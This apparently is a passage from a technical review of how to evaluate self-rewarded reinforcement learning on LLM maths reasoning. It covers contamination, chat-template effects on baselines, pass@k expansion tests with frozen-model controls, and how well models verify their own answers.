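Contests held after a model's training cutoff are the easiest source of unseen problems, and they test the same kind of mathematics as the older benchmarks. Their main weakness is that they are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so if a model answers each once and gets about 10% right, the standard error is roughly 5.5 points. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 16.7% on it with greedy decoding but averaged 6.9% over 16 sampled answers, a gap of almost ten points. Sampling more answers reduces some of this noise, but not the noise that comes from having only 30 problems. A contest is also certain to be unseen only for models trained before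 it was held. A model trained in 2026 could easily have seen AIME 2025 with its solutions.

A generator can produce thousands of problems, set their difficulty and supply a reliable answer key. But generated problems tend to be narrow, so a gain on them may not extend to other kinds of reasoning. The type of problem may be familiar even if the numbers are new, as with word problems that imitate a grade-school textbook. A model can also improve on held-out problems by learning patterns in the generator's output, such as the usual range of its answers.

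Researchers can also write problems by hand and never publish them. A private set can be as varied as a contest and much larger, but outsiders can't check its answer key or see how closely its problems resemble published ones. The set is also hard to keep secret, because a company that hosts a model receives the questions whenever someone tests it. Private sets are therefore safest with open models that researchers run themselves.

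### Scores that start too low

New problems don't make the comparison fair if the test settings lower the untrained model's score. A common cause is the chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Models trained to follow instructions have been trained on many examples of it, but base models generally haven't. Wu's team measured the template's effect on MATH-500 with greedy decoding.

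| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% |

Removing the template added more than 20 points to both base models without changing any weights. Random rewards added about as much in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 70.8%. Against a baseline of 72.2% instead, random rewards added nothing, majority votes added about 4 points and true labels about 6. These figures are approximate, because the two teams used different settings and the trained models might also have scored higher under better ones.

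This also weakens the case that contamination caused the gain. Memorized problems may well explain why the untrained model can reach 72.2%, but if random rewards only bring it back to that score, the gain could be almost entirely format repair. Wu's team partly agree, describing the model as learning the format first and then retrieving answers it already knew.

The template similarly hurts performance on clean tests. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, averaged over 16 answers, from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025 and from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench. A self-reward could therefore appear to improve reasoning on unseen problems just by teaching the model to handle the template.

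Other experiments have the same problem. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards. Most reported starting scores well below those in the models' official releases or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had when others tested the untrained model properly. The usual remedies take almost no extra work: a suitable prompt, a few worked examples, the recommended sampling temperature, a sufficient token limit and a better program for extracting answers.

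Chandak and colleagues' comparison has a weakness: it sets a trained model's score from one evaluation against the untrained model's score from another. Better settings might raise both scores equally, leaving the gain from training unchanged. Settling this requires testing both versions under the same good settings. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual answers, which would make that test possible.

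The program that extracts and checks answers can also change scores. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the extraction method can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points, and describes a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. A model can raise its score under such a checker by learning which notation the checker accepts.

A baseline can also be too high, because contamination can inflate the untrained model's score and leave less room for training to show an effect (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). A contaminated test can therefore hide real learning, as well as make a model seem to have learned when it hasn't.

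In a fair comparison, researchers would try the same few prompts on the trained and untrained models, with and without the template, and use a separate set of problems to pick the best prompt setup for each model. They would set a generous token limit and report how many answers were unfinished or unreadable. The untrained model's majority vote under these settings is the more demanding baseline, because sharpening alone can match it.

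### Changed answers and rescued answers

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates format repair from changed answers more directly. It studies self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its own work and answers again, with no training in between. If the program that extracts answers finds none in the text, the question counts as wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise because the second text is easier for the program to read, even if the model's answer hasn't changed.

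They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The content part covers questions where both answers are readable. It is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The recovered part is the share where the first answer was unreadable and the second was right. The lost part is the share where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable, counted as a negative.

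Reviewing raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by 14.5 points. Recovering answers that were unreadable at first accounted for 13.8 of those points, and changing answers accounted for only 0.7. Across the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, format effects were usually larger than content effects.

Token limits can reverse the result. Under Chen, Qu and Wang's original prompts, models often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and reviewing lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points. With clearer prompts and higher limits, reviewing raised accuracy by 1.0 point. The content part was −0.3 points both times. But for the smallest model on ARC, a set of science questions, the content part went from +4.4 to −4.7 points, so changing the prompt can also affect which answers the model gives.

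An answer might become readable and change at the same time. To test this, they kept the text of the first and second attempts fixed and made the model add a final answer to each, allowing only option letters or digits. Every answer was then readable. In the combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the gain fell a median of 71% of the way from the total gain to the content part. (They count eight such combinations, but only six in their results meet the threshold.) Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the content part of 0.7. Some of the recovered answers may have been real corrections, or the request for a final answer may have helped the model decide.

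Reviewing sometimes improved answers. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the content part was +3.0 points for Qwen3.5-4B. For the two smallest models, the content part was negative in five of six tests, so reviewing usually made their answers worse.

The same split would work for training, with the untrained model's answers in place of the first attempt. Suppose accuracy on 100 problems rises from 50% to 70%. If 16 unreadable answers became right, seven readable ones went from wrong to right and three went from right to wrong, changes to readable answers account for only four of the 20 points. Researchers could then compare that part of the gain between a self-reward and its shuffled control. They would still need a fair prompt, because a template can make a model reason badly while leaving its answers readable, and repairing that damage would count as a change of content.

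### Old skills on new problems

Even with clean problems and a fair baseline, the model may be using a skill it already had. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Haoze Wu, Cheng Wang and colleagues compared rewards on tasks the models had apparently not seen. One was Operation, from a benchmark designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. In the partial-prompt test, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any Operation problem exactly, even when given 80% of its text. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after training.

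| Reward | MATH500 | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8% | 27.2% |
| True labels | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Low entropy | 70.8% | 67.2% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| Wrong labels | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% |
| Format | 55.3% | 37.2% |

Random rewards nearly doubled the score on Operation, a cleaner task than MATH500, so contamination can't be necessary for them to work. The majority vote beat the random reward by 11.9 points on MATH500 but by only 2.8 on Operation, where it also did worse than wrong labels. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vote finished 2 points below the random reward on Operation. Testing only on MATH500 would have made the vote seem much more informative than it was on Operation.

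The starting scores again need caution. The 40.8% on MATH500 is very close to the 40.0% that Mingqi Wu's team measured for this model with the chat template, but they measured 67.6% without it. Compared with that 67.6%, the model scored about 10 points lower after training with random rewards and about 2 points higher after training with the vote. Haoze Wu's team don't report a similar check for Operation. The format reward alone added 10 points there, so at least part of the other gains may also come from better formatting.

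They explain the pattern by how familiar the model is with the task, which they measure by pass@k. When the model can already answer correctly within a few attempts, weak or meaningless rewards can bring that ability out. On SynLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B could hardly solve, true labels raised its score from 1.5% to 42.6%, random rewards to 10.2% and the vote to only 2.8%. The explanation fits most of the results, but the line between familiar and unfamiliar tasks isn't obvious. They count BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, as unfamiliar, even though the model started at 45.2% on it, well above its score on Operation.

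Mao and colleagues also got gains from random rewards on generated problems, so the failure of random rewards on RandomCalculation isn't a general rule. Tests on unseen problems still need a random-reward control.

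## Problems the untrained model does not solve in many attempts

One way to tell a new ability from an old one is to test the model on problems it didn't solve before training. Researchers sample k answers to each problem from the untrained model, keep the problems on which every answer was wrong, train the model and sample k answers again. If training only makes the model's existing answers more likely, the trained model should solve few of these problems. The results are hard to interpret because a model can seem to pass this test without any training, and can fail it even after training with a perfect verifier.

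### Crossing pass@k curves

The test comes from a debate about reinforcement learning with rewards based on known correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k at large k to measure the range of problems a model can solve at all. They argued that if training improved reasoning, the trained model should solve more problems within k attempts than the untrained one. They found that the untrained model could already produce right answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the untrained models usually caught up or overtook them as k grew.

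Suppose an untrained model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves 60 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48 on average and the untrained model five. With 18 attempts, both solve about 60, and with 128 the untrained model solves nearly all 100. The curves cross because the trained model can no longer solve 40 of the problems. They would still cross if it had also learned to solve a few extra problems that the untrained model never could, so a crossing shows that the model lost some abilities but doesn't rule out that it gained others.

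Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training continues for long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training with a suitable curriculum often raised pass@k at both small and large k, while ordinary reinforcement learning was less stable at pass@256. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues note in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) that follow-up studies have found that the range of problems a model can solve expands in some subjects and shrinks in others.

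### MATH-Beyond

Common maths tests are of little use for settling this, because small open models already solve nearly every problem in them when given 1,024 attempts. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test from problems that such models fail. They started with 53,682 problems from two public training sets and removed those whose answers a program might misjudge. They then kept problems that one 7-billion-parameter model couldn't solve in 16 attempts. To exclude problems with wrong answer keys, they required that o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, both stronger models, reproduce the listed answer.

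Random sampling and removing duplicates left 184 problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from 21 models. At least one model failed on 181 of the problems, and all 11 models they class as base models failed on 41. The problems aren't especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their median difficulty as 4 out of 10.

Their main measure is the expansion rate, the share of a base model's unsolved problems that the trained model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

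| Trained model | Method | Unsolved by its base model | Solved after training | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
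| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

Distillation here means fine-tuning on long worked solutions from a stronger model. Models trained this way solved far more of the unsolved problems, which shows that models of this size can learn to solve them. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the two groups of models had different training setups. The groups' starting points also differed. The models trained with reinforcement learning started from versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have already made the easiest gains, while the two Qwen3 models started from base versions.

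The two Nemotron models come from the ProRL project, and the second had more training than the first. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the difference between them as a marginal gain from longer training. The difference is two problems out of 115, which could easily be chance. The result only weakly supports ProRL's claim, but it doesn't refute it, since some of the 11 problems may reflect a real expansion in what the model can solve.

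The table also has no row for the base models sampled a second time. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a base model to solve almost none of the problems it failed to solve before on a new attempt, but another 1,024 answers could include some correct ones by luck.

### What zero successes can establish

If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance of no success in k attempts is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest solve rate that is still reasonably consistent with k failures:

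$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

If the model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, the upper bound on its solve rate is about 2.3%, so it might still solve the problem in one attempt out of 43. The bound falls to about 0.3% after 1,024 failed attempts and about 0.2% after 1,408, but no number of failures shows that the rate is zero.

Selecting the problems that the untrained model never solved also picks out some on which it was unlucky. If the model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 53% chance of getting no right answers in 128 attempts, and a 47% chance of getting at least one in another 128. About a quarter of such problems would therefore look unsolved at first and solved later, with no training in between.

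More attempts don't remove this effect. At k = 1,024, it is greatest for problems with a solve rate of about 0.07%, where the chance of a false gain is again one in four. The number of false gains depends on how many problems have solve rates near this value, which researchers can find out only by sampling the untrained model again.

### Lucky guesses and stricter measures

A model can also reach a right answer without solving the problem. Dragoi and colleagues give an example from OMEGA, a set of generated maths problems. The answers to one group of its probability problems take only 30 values, and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got every problem in that group right at least once with 8,192 attempts. Someone guessing evenly among 30 values would hit the right one within 128 attempts about 99% of the time.

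AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is less effective but still matters over many attempts. If every number were equally likely, the chance of guessing the correct answer at least once would be 12% in 128 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Models don't guess evenly, and a wrong method may lead them to the same few numbers every time, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the risk.

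One stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. This excludes guesses, but a program or another model used to judge the reasoning may make mistakes. Yue and colleagues dealt with guessing by checking some maths solutions by hand and including programming tasks, where a guess is much less likely to pass.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, and model B always solves half the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. But B covers half the problems at both τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, while A covers all of them at 0.2 and none at 0.8.

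They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. If $G(\tau)$ is the share of problems solved with a rate of at least τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

As k grows, nearly all of the weight moves to very low thresholds. At k = 128, the average threshold is 1/129, or less than 1%, so pass@128 mostly measures how many problems the model solves at least occasionally.

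Dragoi and colleagues then compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO training with true answers, on OMEGA problems that differed from the training problems. Averaged over five tasks, Cover@0.2 rose from 14.9% to 22.7% and Cover@0.8 from 1.1% to 12.0%. On the probability task, the untrained model had the best pass@k at large k, but much of this apparent advantage came from problems it rarely solved. Its coverage fell steeply when problems counted only if it solved them in at least 2.5% of attempts.

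Cover@τ guards well against guessing, but it doesn't separate new abilities from old ones. Sharpening can raise a problem's solve rate from 5% to 90%, which improves Cover@0.8. To test for new abilities, researchers would also need a low upper bound on the untrained model's solve rate for the same problem.

### A frozen model that seems to improve

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how often luck alone produces an apparent expansion. They sampled 128 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and 2026, then sampled the same model again without training it. The model never solved 25 of the problems on the first pass, but it solved seven of them on the second, once each, which gives an expansion rate of 28%.

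These successes weren't necessarily guesses. One of the seven problems asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. In its only correct attempt, the model derived 27,904/32,768 and simplified it correctly. The wrong answer that Xu and colleagues print has a different numerator, 30,240, and a different denominator, 32,767, although they say the model's usual mistake was only in the denominator. A stricter measure such as CoT-Pass@k would probably still have counted the correct attempt.

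Requiring at least two right answers removes all seven false expansions. To check whether this works in general, Xu and colleagues used the fresh evaluation of the untrained model at the start of each of their training runs. The 11 evaluations gave 110 ordered before-and-after pairs in which the model had not changed. The table compares the false expansion rate in these pairs with the rates for two trained models, one of which trained on majority votes for the AIME problems themselves.

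| Right answers required in 128 | First frozen pair | All 110 frozen pairs | Majority-vote training on AIME | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

Requiring two right answers gave a false rate of 5.8%, slightly above the rate for majority-vote training. Requiring five nearly eliminated false expansions but also discarded about a third of the expansions from distillation. The right threshold also depends on the test, since requiring two left a false rate of 12.8% on MATH-500. Measuring the false rate takes more repeated evaluations than most experiments have. If Xu and colleagues had used only four of their 11 evaluations, their estimate for two right answers could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%.

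These figures cast some doubt on the lower expansion rates in MATH-Beyond, which counts one right answer in 1,024 attempts as a success. Three of its four reinforcement-learning models had rates below 10%, and the fourth had 21%. The false rate under that criterion on those problems may be quite different from 17.6%, but it is unknown without a frozen control. The distillation results are too large for false successes to affect them much.

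Xu and colleagues' solution is to stop using a threshold. They pool the 11 evaluations, which gives 1,408 answers per problem from the untrained model, and use Fisher's exact test to compare each problem's pooled count with its count after training. Suppose the untrained model was never right and the trained model was right twice in 128 attempts. If training made no difference, the two right answers could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 samples, and the chance that both came from the trained model is

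$$\frac{128}{1536} \times \frac{127}{1535} \approx 0.007.$$

The chance for one right answer would be 0.083, too high to count as evidence. With only one evaluation of the untrained model, the trained model would need seven right answers to reach a similar level of evidence. Because each run involves 60 tests, Xu and colleagues also limited the expected share of false detections to 5%. They then treated each of the 11 frozen evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, and found no improvement in any of them.

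Comparing one greedy answer per problem before and after training can also make an unchanged model appear to have learned some problems and forgotten others. Between two greedy evaluations of the frozen model on 200 MATH-500 problems, six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Most such changes disappeared when Xu and colleagues sent requests to the server one at a time, because processing them in batches slightly alters the calculations.

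### Votes, true answers and a stronger teacher

Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same maths problems, none of which came from AIME. Each run had three rounds of 256 problems. Three of the methods fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on selected solutions. The first used the model's own solutions that matched its majority vote, the second used those that matched the true answer, and the third used correct solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. A fourth method used the majority vote as a reinforcement-learning reward.

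The untrained model solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts, including ten that it never solved. The table shows how many of these each method improved, with one figure per run.

| Training | Change in AIME accuracy (points) | Improved, of 10 never solved | Improved, of 12 solved 1–5 times | Total of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
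| Own solutions, true answers | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Majority-vote reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's solutions | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 10, 11, 8 |

Training on the teacher's solutions improved the model's performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems, while training on the model's own solutions improved it on at most two. That difference is far too large to be luck. On the ten problems the model never solved, however, the teacher's runs together improved performance on five and self-training on two, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.35). With only ten problems, even four against none would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment therefore shows that the teacher helped much more with rarely solved problems, but not that only the teacher could help with unsolved ones.

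Xu and colleagues also write that no self-training run got more than one right answer in 128 on a never-solved problem. This conflicts with their results, which include one detected improvement for majority voting and one for true answers, because detecting an improvement on a problem with no earlier successes requires at least two right answers.

The teacher's advantage might only reflect its larger overall gain. To check, the researchers fitted a statistical model that allows each method to raise the odds of a right answer more on rarely solved problems than on others. The true-answer run had an extra lift of about 3.2 times on the rarely solved problems, and the teacher's extra lift was about 6.8 times larger than that. Their conclusion that self-training raised all problems by a common factor therefore seems too strong, although the teacher clearly helped more on the rarely solved ones.

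The majority-vote results varied so much between runs that a single run could have suggested either a gain or a loss. One of the three runs lowered accuracy, while all three teacher runs raised it by at least 13 points. On a separate set of 175 problems of medium difficulty, one majority-vote run gained about twice as many problems as it lost, and the other two lost more than they gained.

Majority-vote reinforcement learning was even less stable. All three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, after one, two and three rounds, although they used the same training data. In one run, AIME accuracy had risen from 18.3% to 29.5% after the first round, close to the teacher's accuracy. The figures in the table come from the end of a different run, when 76% of answers hit the length limit, so they may well understate what this method can do before it breaks down.

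After self-training, the model also failed some problems it used to solve, as the crossing curves would suggest. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training on true answers gained 149 and lost 106, and majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. In comparable evaluations of frozen models, about ten problems seemed to be gained and eight lost. One lost problem asks for the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The untrained model solved it in 104 of 128 attempts. After majority-vote training, the model was right eight times because it usually miscounted the ones.

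Xu and colleagues tested one model family with about 270 weight updates per run, many fewer than the published methods use, and the true-answer method had only one AIME run. The training problems were also much easier than AIME. In each round, the true-answer method found a usable solution to at least 205 of the 256 problems, so the model was mostly practising what it could already do. They conclude that this kind of short training doesn't expand the model's abilities, but they don't claim that self-training can't.

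### When perfect verification fails the test

The true-answer run matters most for the question of self-verification. Its filter accepted only solutions with the right final answer, which is as good as any self-judge of final answers could be. Yet it improved only two of the 22 rarely solved problems, no more than the best majority-vote run. **A perfect verifier can therefore fail this test, so a self-rewarded model that fails it may still be verifying its answers.**

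A verifier can only choose among the answers a model writes. If the solve rate is 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups of eight samples contain a right answer, and even a perfect judge cannot find one in the other groups. In the theory section's example, the probability of a right answer rose from 1% to over 50% after eight updates, but the example assumed that the reward reached every possible answer. At a 1% solve rate, 92% of groups of eight samples would contain no right answer.

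Xu and colleagues trained the model on problems that were not from AIME, so the filter never judged answers to AIME problems. Any improvement on AIME had to transfer from easier problems. The result therefore depends on how well the model generalizes, as well as on which solutions the filter kept.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows the same limit in a simpler setting. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu taught three small models to do each operation almost perfectly on its own, but never to combine them. The models then tried 150 problems that required both operations, 64 times each, and solved none of them.

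Qu next trained each model by reinforcement learning, with a program that checked every step. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at zero despite this exact verifier, while Gemma-3-1B reached an average pass@1 of 47.6% on the same 150 problems. According to its logs, Gemma improved because it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training, so the reward had correct solutions to reinforce.

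If Gemma solved each of those six training problems once, its success rate was six in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, its 9,600 attempts on the test problems would produce about 0.45 successes on average, so its actual count of zero was the most likely result. A difference in starting ability too small for the test to detect may have determined whether the same verifier had any effect.

Qu could also start the process by giving Qwen3-1.7B 100 worked examples that combined the operations. The model then had a pass@64 of 18%, which reinforcement learning raised to 48.2%. The models were small and the task artificial, but the experiment isolates the cause well because the verifier was perfect throughout and only the supply of correct answers changed.

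### What a pass would show

Suppose a self-rewarded model solves a problem in 49 of 128 attempts, after solving it in none of 1,408 attempts before training. Chance can't explain a change this large, and sharpening of the answers to that one problem is unlikely to explain it either. Training has changed what the model can do in a practical number of attempts. But this doesn't show that the model checked its answers, because other causes could produce the same result.

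A self-rewarded model may solve some of these problems through transfer, meaning that it improved on easier problems and the improvement carried over, as it did for Gemma. Transfer doesn't require a reward that detects errors, since training on wrong majority votes or random rewards has also improved models on problems outside the training set. A self-rewarded model that solves these problems therefore has to be compared, on the same problems, with models trained on those rewards.

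Changes in answer length are another possible cause. An untrained model may fail every time because it stops too early or runs out of tokens before giving an answer. Xu and colleagues' teacher may have helped partly by getting Qwen3-8B to stop less early. About 4% of the model's AIME answers reached the 8,192-token limit before training, and 36% to 46% did after it learned from the teacher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B had already learned from long worked solutions before this experiment. The teacher may therefore have partly brought back a longer style of reasoning that the model already had. If so, some of the most convincing expansion in the study was elicitation.

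Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by setting a generous token limit and prompting the untrained model for longer solutions before counting a problem as unsolved. The limit can hide real gains or create apparent ones, and it probably hid some in the teacher's case.

The most useful addition is a run trained on true answers, with the same training problems and number of updates. If that run also fails on the unsolved problems, the test can't distinguish a good self-judge from a bad one. If it succeeds and the self-rewarded run doesn't, poor judgement is a plausible explanation. If both succeed and a run with shuffled self-rewards fails, the gain must have depended partly on which answers the self-judge rewarded, though it could have favoured those answers for their length or format.

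Problems that the untrained model sometimes solves, but for which its most common answer is wrong, test verification better than problems it never solves, because they give the judge some correct answers to find.

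## Measuring checking apart from solving

Researchers can also measure a model's judgement before any training by asking it to mark answers they already know to be right or wrong. This avoids the noise of training runs, but a model can still mark answers quite accurately without checking them.

### The generation–verification gap

The standard measure comes from Song and colleagues. It is the accuracy a model gains when a verifier's judgements decide which of its answers to keep. For a generator *f* and a verifier *g*, the generation–verification gap is

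$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here *J* is accuracy, $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score for an answer, and *w* turns scores into weights, so $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the generator's output after reweighting. In self-verification, the generator *f* and the verifier *g* are the same model.

Suppose three of a model's ten answers are right, and it accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On average it accepts 2.4 right answers and 1.4 wrong ones. About 63% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 30% of the original ten, so the gap is 33 points. A model that is nearly always right has little room for a gap, so Song and colleagues also divide each problem's gap by the largest gap possible. In this example the largest possible gap is 70 points, from 30% to 100%, so the relative gap is about 47%.

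Base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each generated 128 answers per problem and judged each of their own answers once. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all judging methods. Medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the more stable judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap didn't. The reported gaps are probably slightly too high, because they use the score thresholds that worked best, which can only be found with an answer key.

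The task made a large difference too. The table shows two tasks that Song and colleagues chose as extremes, with results for Qwen-2 models.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Self-rewarding was expected to help little on trivia, since recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. It should help more on Sudoku, because checking a filled grid is much easier than filling one. But only the largest models benefited, even on small 4×4 grids, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

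In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. This seems to contradict the trivia result, but the answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer and asked whether it was correct, while Song's models judged only answers they had written themselves. When a model can recognize the cure but never names it, self-rewarded training has no right answer to reward.

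Davidson's team also found that after training replaced one of these facts with a new one, models accepted both the old and new answers. A test that uses only currently true statements would miss this. The test's difficulty also depends on which wrong answers it includes. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is. For a self-judge, the relevant wrong answers are the ones it writes itself.

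### Single answers, pairs and selection

Papers on self-verification report three kinds of score. The first is the accuracy of the model's verdicts on single answers. The second is how often the model rates a right answer above a wrong one to the same problem. The third is how often the answer it picks from several samples is right.

These scores can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers each problem on a test 20 times, getting 19 answers right on each of 80 easy problems and four right on each of 20 hard ones. A judge accepts every answer to the easy problems and rejects every answer to the hard ones.

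| Measurement | This judge | No judgement at all |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single answers | 92% | 80% (accept everything) |
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 100% |
| Right ranked above wrong, same problem | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the selected answer | 80% | 80% |

The judge is 92% accurate, and its Youden's index of 0.75 is higher than the 0.6 of the 80/20 verifier from the theory section. But it can't distinguish any right answer from a wrong answer to the same problem, so it would have no effect as a GRPO reward.

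*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure of this ability called Within-Question Discrimination. It takes pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and measures how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing scores 50%. Yes/no verdicts produce many ties, and if each tie counts as half, the 80/20 verifier scores 80%. Calculating the score for each problem before averaging keeps problems with more pairs from counting more. A problem with ten right and ten wrong answers has 100 pairs, while one with 19 right and one wrong has only 19.

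A similar caution applies to "verifier gain", which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used to compare 37 models. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. For a single problem, it equals the accuracy a user would gain by resampling until the judge accepts an answer. Calculated over all answers at once, it would be 15 points for the difficulty-only judge, although resampling would gain nothing, since that judge never accepts an answer to a hard problem. Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with real resampling across 144 pairs of models. The two matched more closely with more attempts, so this error may be small for the judges they tested.

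### The Self-Verification Cliff

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Jain measured selection on 86 AIME problems with eight samples each. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's samples was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the one the model chose was right on only 41.9%. Jain describes this as recovering 36% of the available headroom.

Headroom here is the distance between picking a sample at random and always picking a right one when there is one. If *a* is the accuracy of a single sample, the share recovered is

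$$\frac{41.9 - a}{54.7 - a} = 0.36,$$

which implies that *a* is about 34.7%. The headroom was therefore about 20 points, and self-selection recovered about seven of them. In whole problems, the model chose correctly on 36 and missed a right answer on another 11, while a random choice would have been right on about 30.

A good judge can still recover a low share of the headroom, because selection gets harder as the number of samples grows. The 80/20 verifier picks the right answer from a pair 80% of the time. If only one of eight answers is right, it also accepts 1.4 wrong ones on average, and a random choice among the accepted answers is right about 42% of the time. That recovers about a third of the headroom, close to GPT-5.4-mini's result. The two aren't directly comparable, because the verifier would recover more on problems with several right samples. But a judge good enough to train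 on could easily show a cliff of this size.

Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. The stronger generator had the larger absolute gap between what it could produce and what it selected, and Jain concludes from this that the cliff widens as models get better. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and an absolute gap can grow just because there is more headroom.

Jain also tested outside verifiers. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, differences of three and two problems out of 86. Even if the stronger verifier gained three problems and lost none, a split that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The direction is still plausible, since Song and colleagues also found that stronger verifiers produced larger gaps.

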